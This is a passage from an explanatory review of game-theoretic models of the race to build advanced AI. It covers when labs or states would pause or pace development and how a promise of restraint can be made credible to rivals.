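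The premium is negative for a developer that thinks its rival is safer. Askell and colleagues quote a promise OpenAI made in 2018 for a case like this. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

### The case for an assurance game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to a popular argument by Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes slowing down. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is possible because countries can build the weapons without using them. Building AGI, he says, is the same act as using it, and a country that holds back cannot retaliate if its rival builds a safe AGI. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

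The essay models two sides that can each build superintelligence or not. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it safely, that side gains $W$ and the other loses as much. With probability $r$, the builder loses control and both sides suffer a loss of $D$. If both build, each is equally likely to get there first. A side whose rival has paused gains by building only if $(1-r)W$ is larger than $rD$, so the game is an assurance game if

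$$r>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50 percent, as Ash thinks, for the race to be an assurance game. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on the harm from losing, so the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Even when an agreement is possible, it may need a lot of trust. With the same payoffs, a side should pause only if its belief that the other will pause is above $(1-r)W/(rD)$. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side needs certainty at a risk of 10 percent, 81 percent confidence at 12 percent, and 44 percent confidence at 20 percent. If losing were also five times as bad as winning is good, the 44 percent would rise to 71 percent. Ash's worry therefore makes cooperation harder, but he is wrong that it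 makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part, and it quotes an objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner that applies here. He wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable in a close race, because a side could break out too easily and each would fear that the other was about to. He could accept every number in the essay and still expect both sides to race.

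The most damaging of several other objections from readers was that, to someone who hopes to shape the whole future according to their own values, winning might be at least as good as doom is bad. This can change which game the two sides are playing. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 75 percent. The same reader noted that a leader might also hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. The author replied that few government decision-makers think this way, though the heads of AI companies might.

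The reader also doubted that losing would be so bad, since a winner would be unlikely to wipe out the other side and might share many of its values. If losing did no harm, the trust needed at a 20 percent risk would fall from 44 to 29 percent. At risks below about 5 percent, though, both sides would prefer joint racing to joint pausing. Game theorists call this deadlock, and a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same structure.

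Another reader proposed a game in which everyone dies if anyone builds, so neither side has any reason to build. The author replied that this holds only if doom is certain. But if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, racing would add danger even when the rival was racing too, so pausing could be the better choice whatever the other side did, even at lower risks.

### Facts, logic and the difference between states and companies

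Most of the disagreement is about facts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute its assumptions. They think supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its private benefits, and neglect the alternatives. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This matters a great deal in an assurance game, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where opponents race anyway.

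*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI competition as a coordination failure partly because everyone would be better off if all developers showed restraint than if all accelerated. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so it doesn't show which one developers face. To tell them apart, we also need to know whether a developer would still race if it were sure its rivals would not.

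*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma between two economies, each of which values its own capability minus $\psi$ times its rival's. The formula doesn't include disaster, so an economy that pauses alone can only be worse off. If capability is all that counts, joint restraint is better than joint racing only if $\psi$ is above 1, meaning that each economy minds its rival's capability more than it values its own.

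Much of the evidence for a prisoner's dilemma therefore concerns states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. A state that loses the race may fear for its sovereignty, which is why Tan gives the follower none of the prize. A company that loses may fail, but its owners and staff can still benefit from a rival's safe AGI. Because losing is less harmful for a company, it should need less trust in its rivals before it paces. But a company usually has to trust more than one rival.

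The 2026 essay switches between the two kinds of player. It cites Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as putting the risk of AI takeover at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given the companies' own beliefs. But the beliefs of American executives show at most how American companies rank the outcomes. Whether China would match a pause depends on how its government ranks them.

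## When can one developer's slowdown start a lasting joint slowdown?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and infer that each firm would slow down, but only if its rivals did, which is how players rank outcomes in an assurance game.

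Each player in a payoff table chooses only once, so we can't use one to work out whether a firm could start a pause by slowing first. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A firm that moves with the threshold at speed $g$ is pacing.

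The risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold, and it rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above it. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

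$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. In the paper's main example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is a half. If both firms race for a tenth of a unit of time, both firms' profits rise by 11 percent. If only one races, its profits rise by 22 percent and the other's fall by 10 percent. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger.

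### Three ranges of danger

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold, and each currently earns profits at a rate of 1. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without any risk. If both race forever, profits grow at the faster rate $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard works like an extra discount on the future. With a discount rate $r$, the two futures are worth

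$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a permanent race worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. In the example, $r$ is 3 and the actual hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. In a race from the threshold, the actual hazard starts at zero, passes 0.9 after 0.28 units of time and keeps rising. The effective hazard is 0.9, so $P$ is 0.4 and $R$ is about 0.345.

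Two cutoffs determine how the firms can behave.

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is 0.5 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 0.5 and $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The cutoffs are the costs of slowing down together and of slowing down alone. When both firms slow from full speed to $g$, each gives up growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. A firm that slows alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The cutoffs differ by $(1-g)\beta$, so the range between them, where the outcome depends on expectations, exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

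Below the lower cutoff, no promise or threat can make pacing last. A firm that starts level with its rival and races gets at least $R$ whatever the rival does, since the most the rival can do is race too. If $R$ is larger than $P$, the firm will race.

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms pace only from some starting points. If they are level but too far above the threshold, the loss from waiting for safety to catch up exceeds the benefit, so both race. With a flat hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, level firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 of it, a distance that safety covers in 0.12 units of time. A joint slowdown therefore has to begin before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

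### The leader's choice

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is exactly on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profits stay constant because the effects of its progress and its rival's cancel out. Those profits have a present value of 0.150, and the leader's payoff after the follower catches up counts at 55 percent of its value.

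If both firms then pace, the future is worth 0.4 at that point, and the leader's total is about 0.370. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race too, the future is worth 0.345, and the leader's total is 0.3396. The leader would get 0.3448 by racing from the start.

The leader's slowdown leads to lasting safety if the leader expects its rival to pace after catching up, but the leader won't slow down if it expects the rival to race on. By slowing down, the leader loses only about 1.5 percent if the rival races on and gains about 7 percent if the rival paces, so slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to pace.

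The larger the lead, the more confident the leader must be that its rival will pace after catching up. The required confidence is 7 percent for a lead of 0.05 and 48 percent for a lead of 0.2. Once the lead is above about 0.29, racing forever is better than slowing at once, even if the rival is certain to pace. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a leader with a small lead could take few precautions. Here a small lead makes caution easier to justify, because the leader has less to give up.

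The follower races until it catches up, whether or not it wants a joint slowdown. A follower that wants one still has a reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive slowing down is to the leader. The leader therefore can't tell what the follower intends by watching it catch up, and finds out only once they are level, after it has given up its lead.

Only the leader can lower the danger by slowing down. If the firm that slows is level with its rival or behind it, the frontier moves at the rival's speed and the hazard stays the same. If the rival never slows, the leader's slowdown lowers the danger only until the rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would take roughly a year to catch up with a leader that stopped entirely. With that lead, a leader that slowed to half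 speed would be caught after roughly two years.

### Renewed racing as a threat

Once both firms are pacing, either could still try to break away. Fudenberg and Koh show that a rule can prevent this if both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and both race forever after any departure. In the example, a firm that breaks away gets a future worth 0.345 instead of 0.4.

A threat to race works only if the firm would carry it out. It would do so when the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, since racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Under this condition, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will reach. The proof allows the two firms to have different profit functions. If either firm prefers joint racing at any of those levels, pacing can't last, however much the other wants it.

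In this model, even a developer that cares a great deal about disasters can convincingly threaten to race if its rival does, because joining a race that the rival has started is assumed to add no danger. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues uses the same assumption. If the follower's system could also cause a disaster, a cautious developer would be more reluctant to retaliate, and a rival that knew this could exploit it.

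Cooperating firms don't always choose the safest option. If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ above the threshold, $\lambda$ lies between the two cutoffs, and $r+\lambda<\alpha$, the firms can sustain an arrangement in which they accept the risk and alternate, with one racing while the other waits. This gives both a higher payoff than pacing does. The example's discount rate is too high for this arrangement, but more patient firms might settle on it.

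### How long capabilities can stay hidden

So far, we have assumed that each firm can always see the other's capability. In practice, a company's best internal models are often more capable than the ones it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, $L$, between developing a model and deploying it. Until a developer deploys a model, rivals can't see it, and it earns no profit and creates no danger.

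A firm that secretly starts racing has $L$ units of time before its rival notices. By then its lead is $(1-g)L$, and since the rival can't go faster than full speed, the lead is permanent. If the rival races from that point on, secret racing is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds,$$

where $\Lambda_s$ is the hazard added up over the first $s$ units of the race. The first integral covers the period before the rival notices. The factor in front of the second is the extra profit from the permanent lead. $B(L)$ rises with the lag, and pacing lasts only if it is no larger than $P$.

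The table applies the formulas to a flat hazard above the threshold and keeps the example's other values. Pacing together is worth 0.4 in every row. The third column is for a leader at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, in the version without a lag.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Confidence the leader needs before slowing | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | pacing cannot last | pacing cannot last |
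| 0.6 | 0.385 | no confidence is enough | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 69% | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 17% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0% | any |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that raced in secret for 0.61 units of time would end with a lead of 0.30 and profits 36 percent higher than if the firms had raced side by side, just enough to make up for the danger. At a hazard of 1 or more, secret racing isn't worth the risk even if nobody ever notices. But joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, because when two level firms both expect a race, neither can reduce the danger by slowing alone.

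Openness helps here because a firm can respond to what it observes, whereas in some of the one-shot races described earlier it made things worse by showing close competitors how close they were. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator.

Their version with a lag probably understates the problem because it treats an undeployed model as harmless. In May 2026, METR, which evaluates frontier models, published an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret endangers its rival before the rival can respond.

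### Faster safety progress and more patience

Faster safety progress encourages racing by making it less dangerous, but it also encourages pacing by reducing the growth that firms give up when they pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. With a flat hazard of 0.9 and the same profits as before, only racing is an equilibrium of the two if the speed of safety research, $g$, is below 0.1, and only pacing is if $g$ is above 0.55. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.56 would therefore remove the racing equilibrium.

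This doesn't work if the danger close to the threshold is small. When the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability. With the example's profits and discount rate, that happens whenever the hazard is less than four times the distance.

Patience helps if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the discount rate in the example falls from 3 to 2, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, and racing stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

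### If stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes only from advancing, so once both firms have stopped they keep their profits without further risk. Gan calls the danger of moving to a stronger model "step hazard" and the danger of running the current model "state hazard", which is the only kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

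Suppose profits have the same form as before and the hazard rises as the technology advances. A firm whose rival has stopped will also stop once the hazard reaches $\alpha$. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, either can end the race at that point by stopping, because it knows that its rival will follow. A similar argument works with more than two firms, where each knows that the rest will stop one after another.

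A firm that stops before the hazard reaches $\alpha$ doesn't cause its rival to stop, even though both would do better if they stopped together as soon as the hazard reached $\alpha-\beta$. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and a hazard of $0.1e^{0.4t}$, stopping together would be best at time 2.3, but the firms race until 4.0, and the chance of a disaster between those times is 46 percent.

If firms could restart, the threat of renewed racing might keep them at the earlier stopping point, just as it sustains pacing in the later paper. Fudenberg and Koh add that the same threats could keep a race going past the point where it would have ended if stopping were irreversible.

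They also consider danger that persists after firms stop. In that case, firms respond to how fast the danger is growing rather than its size. A higher but constant background risk makes firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. They conjecture that if the second firm's technology adds to the danger, one firm's exit could encourage its rival to continue, because the race would then be safer.

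### Slow news and doubts about the rival

In another version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh work out an example with a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$. For each unit of current profits, racing forever is worth 1.18 and a joint stop is worth 10. Because the gain from a joint stop is so large, stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival learns of it slowly. Racing forever can be an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 units of time, although a disaster arrives after one unit on average. If the average delay is shorter, the firms stop in every equilibrium, but a little late, because each would like the other to stop first.

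Doubt about whether the rival is willing to stop is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, perhaps because the rival doesn't believe in the danger. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units of time, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to the other being willing to stop.

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
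- Between 9 and 17 percent, they can stop together at a date they both expect, but neither will go first, and racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 17 percent, going first can pay. If each firm puts the probability at 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms nevertheless race forever is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is so high, at 1. If the hazard is 0.55, just above $\alpha$, a firm must be about 44 percent confident before going first is worthwhile.

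Faster news makes stopping first more worthwhile, because the rival responds sooner. But it also gives a firm that had planned to stop at an agreed date a reason to wait a little and check that the other has really stopped. With the original numbers and 8 percent confidence, the firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between 0.6 and 2.3, they race in every equilibrium, and if it is below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Below about 5 percent confidence, even instant news doesn't help.

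### More firms, and safety research that responds

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has two firms, whereas Gan's scenario has three. With two followers, the slowdown fails if either keeps racing. If the payoffs stayed the same and the followers decided independently, a leader that needed to be 17 percent confident that a single rival would follow would need to be 41 percent confident in each of two.

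Safety also advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a limit on risk instead slows development and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The results above suggest that pacing becomes easier to sustain if a slowdown speeds up safety in this way.

But *Agreements Have a Clock* also has a follower that keeps racing and whose systems can cause a catastrophe. Limits on risk fail in that model because they slow the leader late, when capability and danger are both high, and the follower can then catch up. In one scenario, the best limit on the leader's research lowers the global probability of catastrophe to 57 percent, 33 percentage points of which come from the follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that stays behind causes no danger.

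### If one firm cares more

In the main model, the two firms have identical preferences. Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing would be easier and permanent racing rarer if both firms counted social losses. We can use the formulas to work out what happens if only firm A's preferences change.

Suppose A counts a disaster as an extra loss of $m$ times its current profits. A permanent race is then worth $R(1-\lambda m)$ to A, while safe pacing is still worth $P$. At an effective hazard of 0.9, if $m$ is above 0.037, A will slow down while it is ahead even if it is sure that its rival, B, will keep racing. That loss is about 9 percent of what A's business would be worth if both firms paced. Such a small preference is enough because, without it, slowing alone was already a close decision.

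If $m$ is 0.1, a quarter of the value of the business, A slows down alone at any hazard above 0.77 instead of 1, and prefers joint pacing to joint racing at any hazard above 0.4 instead of 0.5. B's cutoffs don't change. At a hazard of 0.45, A would like both to pace, but B does better by racing whatever A does, so there is no lasting slowdown. At 0.9, B is willing to pace if it expects A to, so A's slowdown can lead to a lasting one. If B keeps racing, A gains only the time that B needs to catch up.

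A's preference can also matter when B leads. B then needs to be 17 percent confident that A will pace after drawing level. A's concern about disasters gives B a reason for that confidence, but only if B knows about the concern and believes it is real.

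## What makes a promise of restraint believable to competitors?

Competitors have two reasons to doubt a developer's promise to slow down. The developer may want to break the promise once it becomes harder to keep, for instance when another company releases a stronger model or investors lose patience. It may also break the promise in secret and build a lead before anyone can react. A promise can work without removing these doubts completely. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4 for joint pacing and 2 for joint racing, a rival paces if it is at least two thirds sure that the developer will pace too.

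### Revealing a preference and binding an action

A developer can convince its rivals that it wants to keep its promise, or it can set things up so that it would keep the promise even if it didn't want to. Political scientists call these signalling and commitment. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that international relations scholars often confused the two until James Fearon clarified the distinction.

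Suppose a rival, B, thinks developer A is as likely to be cautious as reckless. A cautious A would pace alongside B, while a reckless A would race whatever B did. A then publishes a pledge to pace. Every cautious developer would make this pledge, and a reckless one would make it with probability $q$. Once B has seen the pledge, its confidence that A is cautious is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5q}=\frac{1}{1+q},$$

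which is at least two thirds only if $q$ is at most a half. Out of 100 such developers, 50 are cautious and all of them pledge. If 25 of the reckless ones pledge too, two thirds of the pledges come from cautious developers. If 40 do, the share is only 56 percent and B keeps racing.

B starts at even odds that the developer is cautious and needs odds of two to one, so cautious developers must be at least twice as likely to pledge as reckless ones. If B had started at 20 percent confidence, cautious developers would have to be at least eight times as likely to pledge. A pledge that requires no sacrifice and carries no penalty if broken can't meet either requirement, because reckless developers would make it as readily as cautious ones. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

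B may still learn something when a developer refuses a pledge that is easy to make. If all cautious developers and 80 percent of reckless ones sign, a signature raises B's confidence that the developer is cautious only from 50 to 56 percent, but a refusal lowers it to zero.

### Costs paid in advance and costs paid on breach

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for state leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating consequences that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters at home. An AI developer sinks a cost if it holds back a finished model for three months. It ties its hands if it promises its staff that it will pace its development and many of them would resign if it broke the promise.

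Suppose a reckless developer has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with 5 for racing against a pacer, 4 for joint pacing and 2 for joint racing. Without a pledge, A and B both race, and A gets 2. If A pledges to pace and B believes it, B paces. A cautious A then paces too and gets 4, while a reckless A races and gets 5. Being believed is therefore worth 2 to a cautious A and 3 to a reckless A. A reckless A would match any sum that a cautious A was willing to sink into the pledge, so B would learn nothing from the spending.

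The result is different in the two-developer example with a prize of 100. A developer that counts a disaster as an extra loss of 50 gets 10 if both are fast and 40 if both are careful, so it gains 30 if its pledge makes B careful. A developer that counts a disaster only as losing the prize gets 30 if both are fast and 48 if B alone is careful, a gain of 18. Only the cautious developer would accept a sunk cost between 18 and 30 to make B careful. Sunk costs can therefore reveal caution if a cautious developer values the lower risk more than a reckless one values a better chance of winning.

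Suppose instead that A pays a penalty of $k$ if it breaks the pledge. When B paces, a reckless A gets $5-k$ by racing and 4 by keeping its word. If $k$ is below 1, a reckless A breaks the pledge. Every reckless developer would then make the pledge, so B's confidence stays at 50 percent. If $k$ is above 1, even a reckless developer keeps its word, and B can pace without knowing which kind it faces. The penalty matters only if somebody discovers the breach, so if the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

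Many actions sink costs and tie hands at once, as Slantchev argues military moves do. A developer that moves researchers from capabilities to safety, for example, loses progress immediately and would need time to rebuild its capabilities teams if it wanted to race again.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due over time whatever the signaller does, as when a company pays for a permanent team of outside inspectors. Reducible costs fall due at the start, but the signaller can recover them later. For example, a developer could deposit money with an independent body and get it back after two years of pacing. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could improve credibility when high, and reducible costs could do so even when low.

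In the example, a deposit of more than 1 would hold even a reckless developer to its promise, just as a penalty would. Unlike a penalty, a deposit is paid in advance, so nobody has to collect it after a breach.

### Giving up the freedom to act

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed how a negotiator can gain strength by giving up options. One of his examples is a time lock on a bank vault, which makes it pointless to threaten the staff because they can't open the vault. An AI developer could similarly lease half its computing power to customers for two years on contracts it couldn't cancel. It would then be unable to train at full speed, and rivals who could inspect the contracts would not have to trust its intentions.

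A promise of restraint is less believable if someone can release the developer from it, and usually someone can. Schelling describes a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can then bargain with the third party to release the buyer. Similarly, a developer could buy its computing power back from its customers if racing became attractive enough. Schelling adds that release is harder to arrange when there are many third parties, because someone has to bring them all into the negotiation.

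Schelling's analysis also explains why some promises bind better than others. A company can stake its reputation only on conduct that outsiders can observe, so it risks little by making a public promise about secret training runs. Schelling recommends tying threats to visible acts, even acts that don't matter in themselves. A promise is also weaker if it leaves room for judgement, because the company can look for an interpretation that permits what it wants to do. A limit on the computing power used in any training run before a given date leaves less room for judgement than a promise not to train models with unacceptable risks.

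He also suggests dividing a large commitment into small steps, so that people can watch the early ones. Suppose A promises an extra month of testing before each of its next four releases, and a reckless developer would have an 80 percent chance of keeping each promise. After three kept promises, B's confidence rises from 50 to 66 percent, just short of two thirds, and after four it reaches 71 percent. But if a reckless developer would keep every small promise in order to break a large one later, B learns nothing from these four.

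A promise that a developer can't break still binds it if a less careful rival pulls ahead, or if safety research succeeds sooner than expected. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands because they want to stay flexible, and companies have similar reasons to avoid it.

### Restraint after a shift in power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory of commitment to states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that none of them would start a war to stop it from getting such AI. This is a promise about using AI, whereas pacing is a promise about developing it, but the temptation to break either promise grows once it is made.

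A penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If racing against a pacer is worth 5 to a reckless developer, a penalty of 2 is enough to stop it. If better models raise that value to 8, the penalty has to be above 4.

Their type shift problem is that the people who make a promise may leave or change their minds. Suppose B is 90 percent sure that A is cautious today, and that a cautious A has a 10 percent chance of turning reckless each year. B's confidence falls to 73 percent after two years and to 66 percent after three, which is too low for B to pace.

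Patell and Guest think that sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one by avoiding a preventive war, because it could later dominate its adversaries. It would therefore accept these costs and wait, as the reckless developer did in the prisoner's dilemma. Tied hands may not help much either, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

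They are more optimistic about reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a deposit of chips large enough to outweigh the gains from domination might be politically impossible. If the United States were powerful enough, it could also attack the host, though it would have to attack the adversary at the same time.

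Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option altogether. Under such a guarantee, the United States would build only AI systems that lacked certain military capabilities or refused to use them. Adversaries would have to verify that every known system had these limits and that no others existed. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's weights can remove them cheaply. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor.

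Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if adversaries are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Making it credible is easier under realistic uncertainty, because the United States only has to make adversaries confident enough in its restraint not to attack, and perhaps only until they catch up.

Penalties deter companies from breaking a promise to pace more than they deter states, because a company that breaks its promise still has to face courts, employees, customers and rivals that can start racing again. This would change if the breach gave the company a lead that nobody could close. The type shift problem is at least as serious for companies, because their chief executives, boards and owners can change quickly.

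### What a company can offer

The table compares six devices that a company could use to support a promise to pace.

| Device | What rivals learn | Who can check | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | At what level of capability the company says it will add safeguards or stop | Anyone can read the policy, but only insiders and evaluators can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold | Rewrite the policy or interpret it narrowly |
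| Board or trust control | That people other than the managers can stop a project | Lawyers and investors can read the company's charter, but outsiders rarely see decisions | Replace the members, amend the charter or withhold information |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | How capable the internal models are, and whether staff follow the policy | The evaluators directly, and rivals through their reports | End or narrow the access, or delay the reports |
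| Compute reporting | How much computing power the company has and, in a detailed report, how it uses it | Auditors, governments and suppliers | Relabel the work or use undeclared capacity |
| Legal liability | That harm or false statements would cost the company money | Courts, usually after the event | Settle, insure, lobby for a weaker law or go bankrupt |
| Contracts | That a named party can claim damages for a breach | The parties and the courts | Renegotiate or pay the damages |

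Published thresholds are easy to adopt, so reckless developers can adopt them too. They are useful mainly because they define what counts as a breach, so that evaluators can check for one and courts can enforce the thresholds.

Control by a board or trust resembles what Schelling calls the use of a bargaining agent. An agent whose instructions are hard to change, or whose incentives differ from the principal's, can hold a position that the principal would abandon. Trustees who own no shares lose no money when they delay a profitable model. But they depend on managers for information, and rivals can't easily tell whether they would use their power. Rivals would learn more from the first time the trustees stopped a valuable project than from the charter.

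The most direct way to ease rivals' fear of a secret breach is to give outside evaluators inside access. Their findings reassure rivals only if the evaluators can publish them without the company's permission, and if the company can't easily dismiss them. Access also has drawbacks. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes tensions between transparency, privacy and security. An evaluator who sees a company's models also sees secrets that rivals would like to have, so a company may prefer to let evaluators confirm a few agreed facts and publish only those.

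Rivals can learn less from compute reports than the precise figures suggest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. A report of the total would not show whether Anthropic had slowed its capability research, because it could move the same chips from customers to training. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to them. A developer that has committed to chips built for training has more to lose by slowing down, so its rivals have more reason to doubt that it will.

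Schelling describes a company's legal "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend money to a company or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued. Liability for a catastrophe adds little if the company would be bankrupt anyway, since it would have nothing more to lose. Liability for breaking the promise is more useful because it applies before any harm occurs. Contracts can create this liability, for instance by entitling customers to refunds if evaluators find that the company has broken its training limits. A contract with a competitor would bind the two companies most directly, but courts may not enforce it. Schelling's example is an agreement on prices, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could have the same problem.

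These devices are stronger together. A company could let outside evaluators judge whether it had crossed a published threshold, and forfeit a deposit if they found that it had. Without the evaluators, it could cross the threshold in secret. The deposit means that punishment for a breach doesn't depend entirely on rivals. To undo this arrangement, the company would have to dismiss the evaluators in public, which would warn its rivals.

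### Promises a developer may be unable to keep

A developer can also make a sincere promise that turns out to be impossible to keep. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines two promises that a lab might make together. The first is to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. The second is to reach every level of capability at most 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake it.

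In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the lab knew nothing about making it safe. Safety research must therefore halve the danger 5.8 times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the lab 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

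Gan also constructs a plan that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after that year the lab can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under this plan customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive.

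Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a rival has reason to doubt both promises even if it trusts the lab completely. A lab can more safely promise an action, such as a pause or a limit on the share of its computing power spent on capability research. It controls these actions whatever safety research achieves, though the remaining risk is then uncertain.

Rivals can also check actions more easily than hazard levels. According to Gan, to enforce a ceiling on hazard, someone has to assess the hazard. To enforce a pause, inspectors have to confirm that no one is using computing power to train or improve models or, if safety research continues, that the safety work is real. To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety, they have to agree on how to classify each use. Gan assumes throughout that the lab follows the rule, and so leaves open whether it would.

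Promises that developers can easily keep may also achieve little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that requiring every racing lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while the risk would be 4 percent if the labs coordinated. A company may truthfully advertise its safety spending without having promised to slow down.

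### Seeing a breach in time

If B discovers a breach early enough, it can start racing again, which leaves a reckless A with 2 instead of 5. So even without any other penalty, a reckless A does better by keeping its promise if B has at least a one in three chance of discovering a breach in time.

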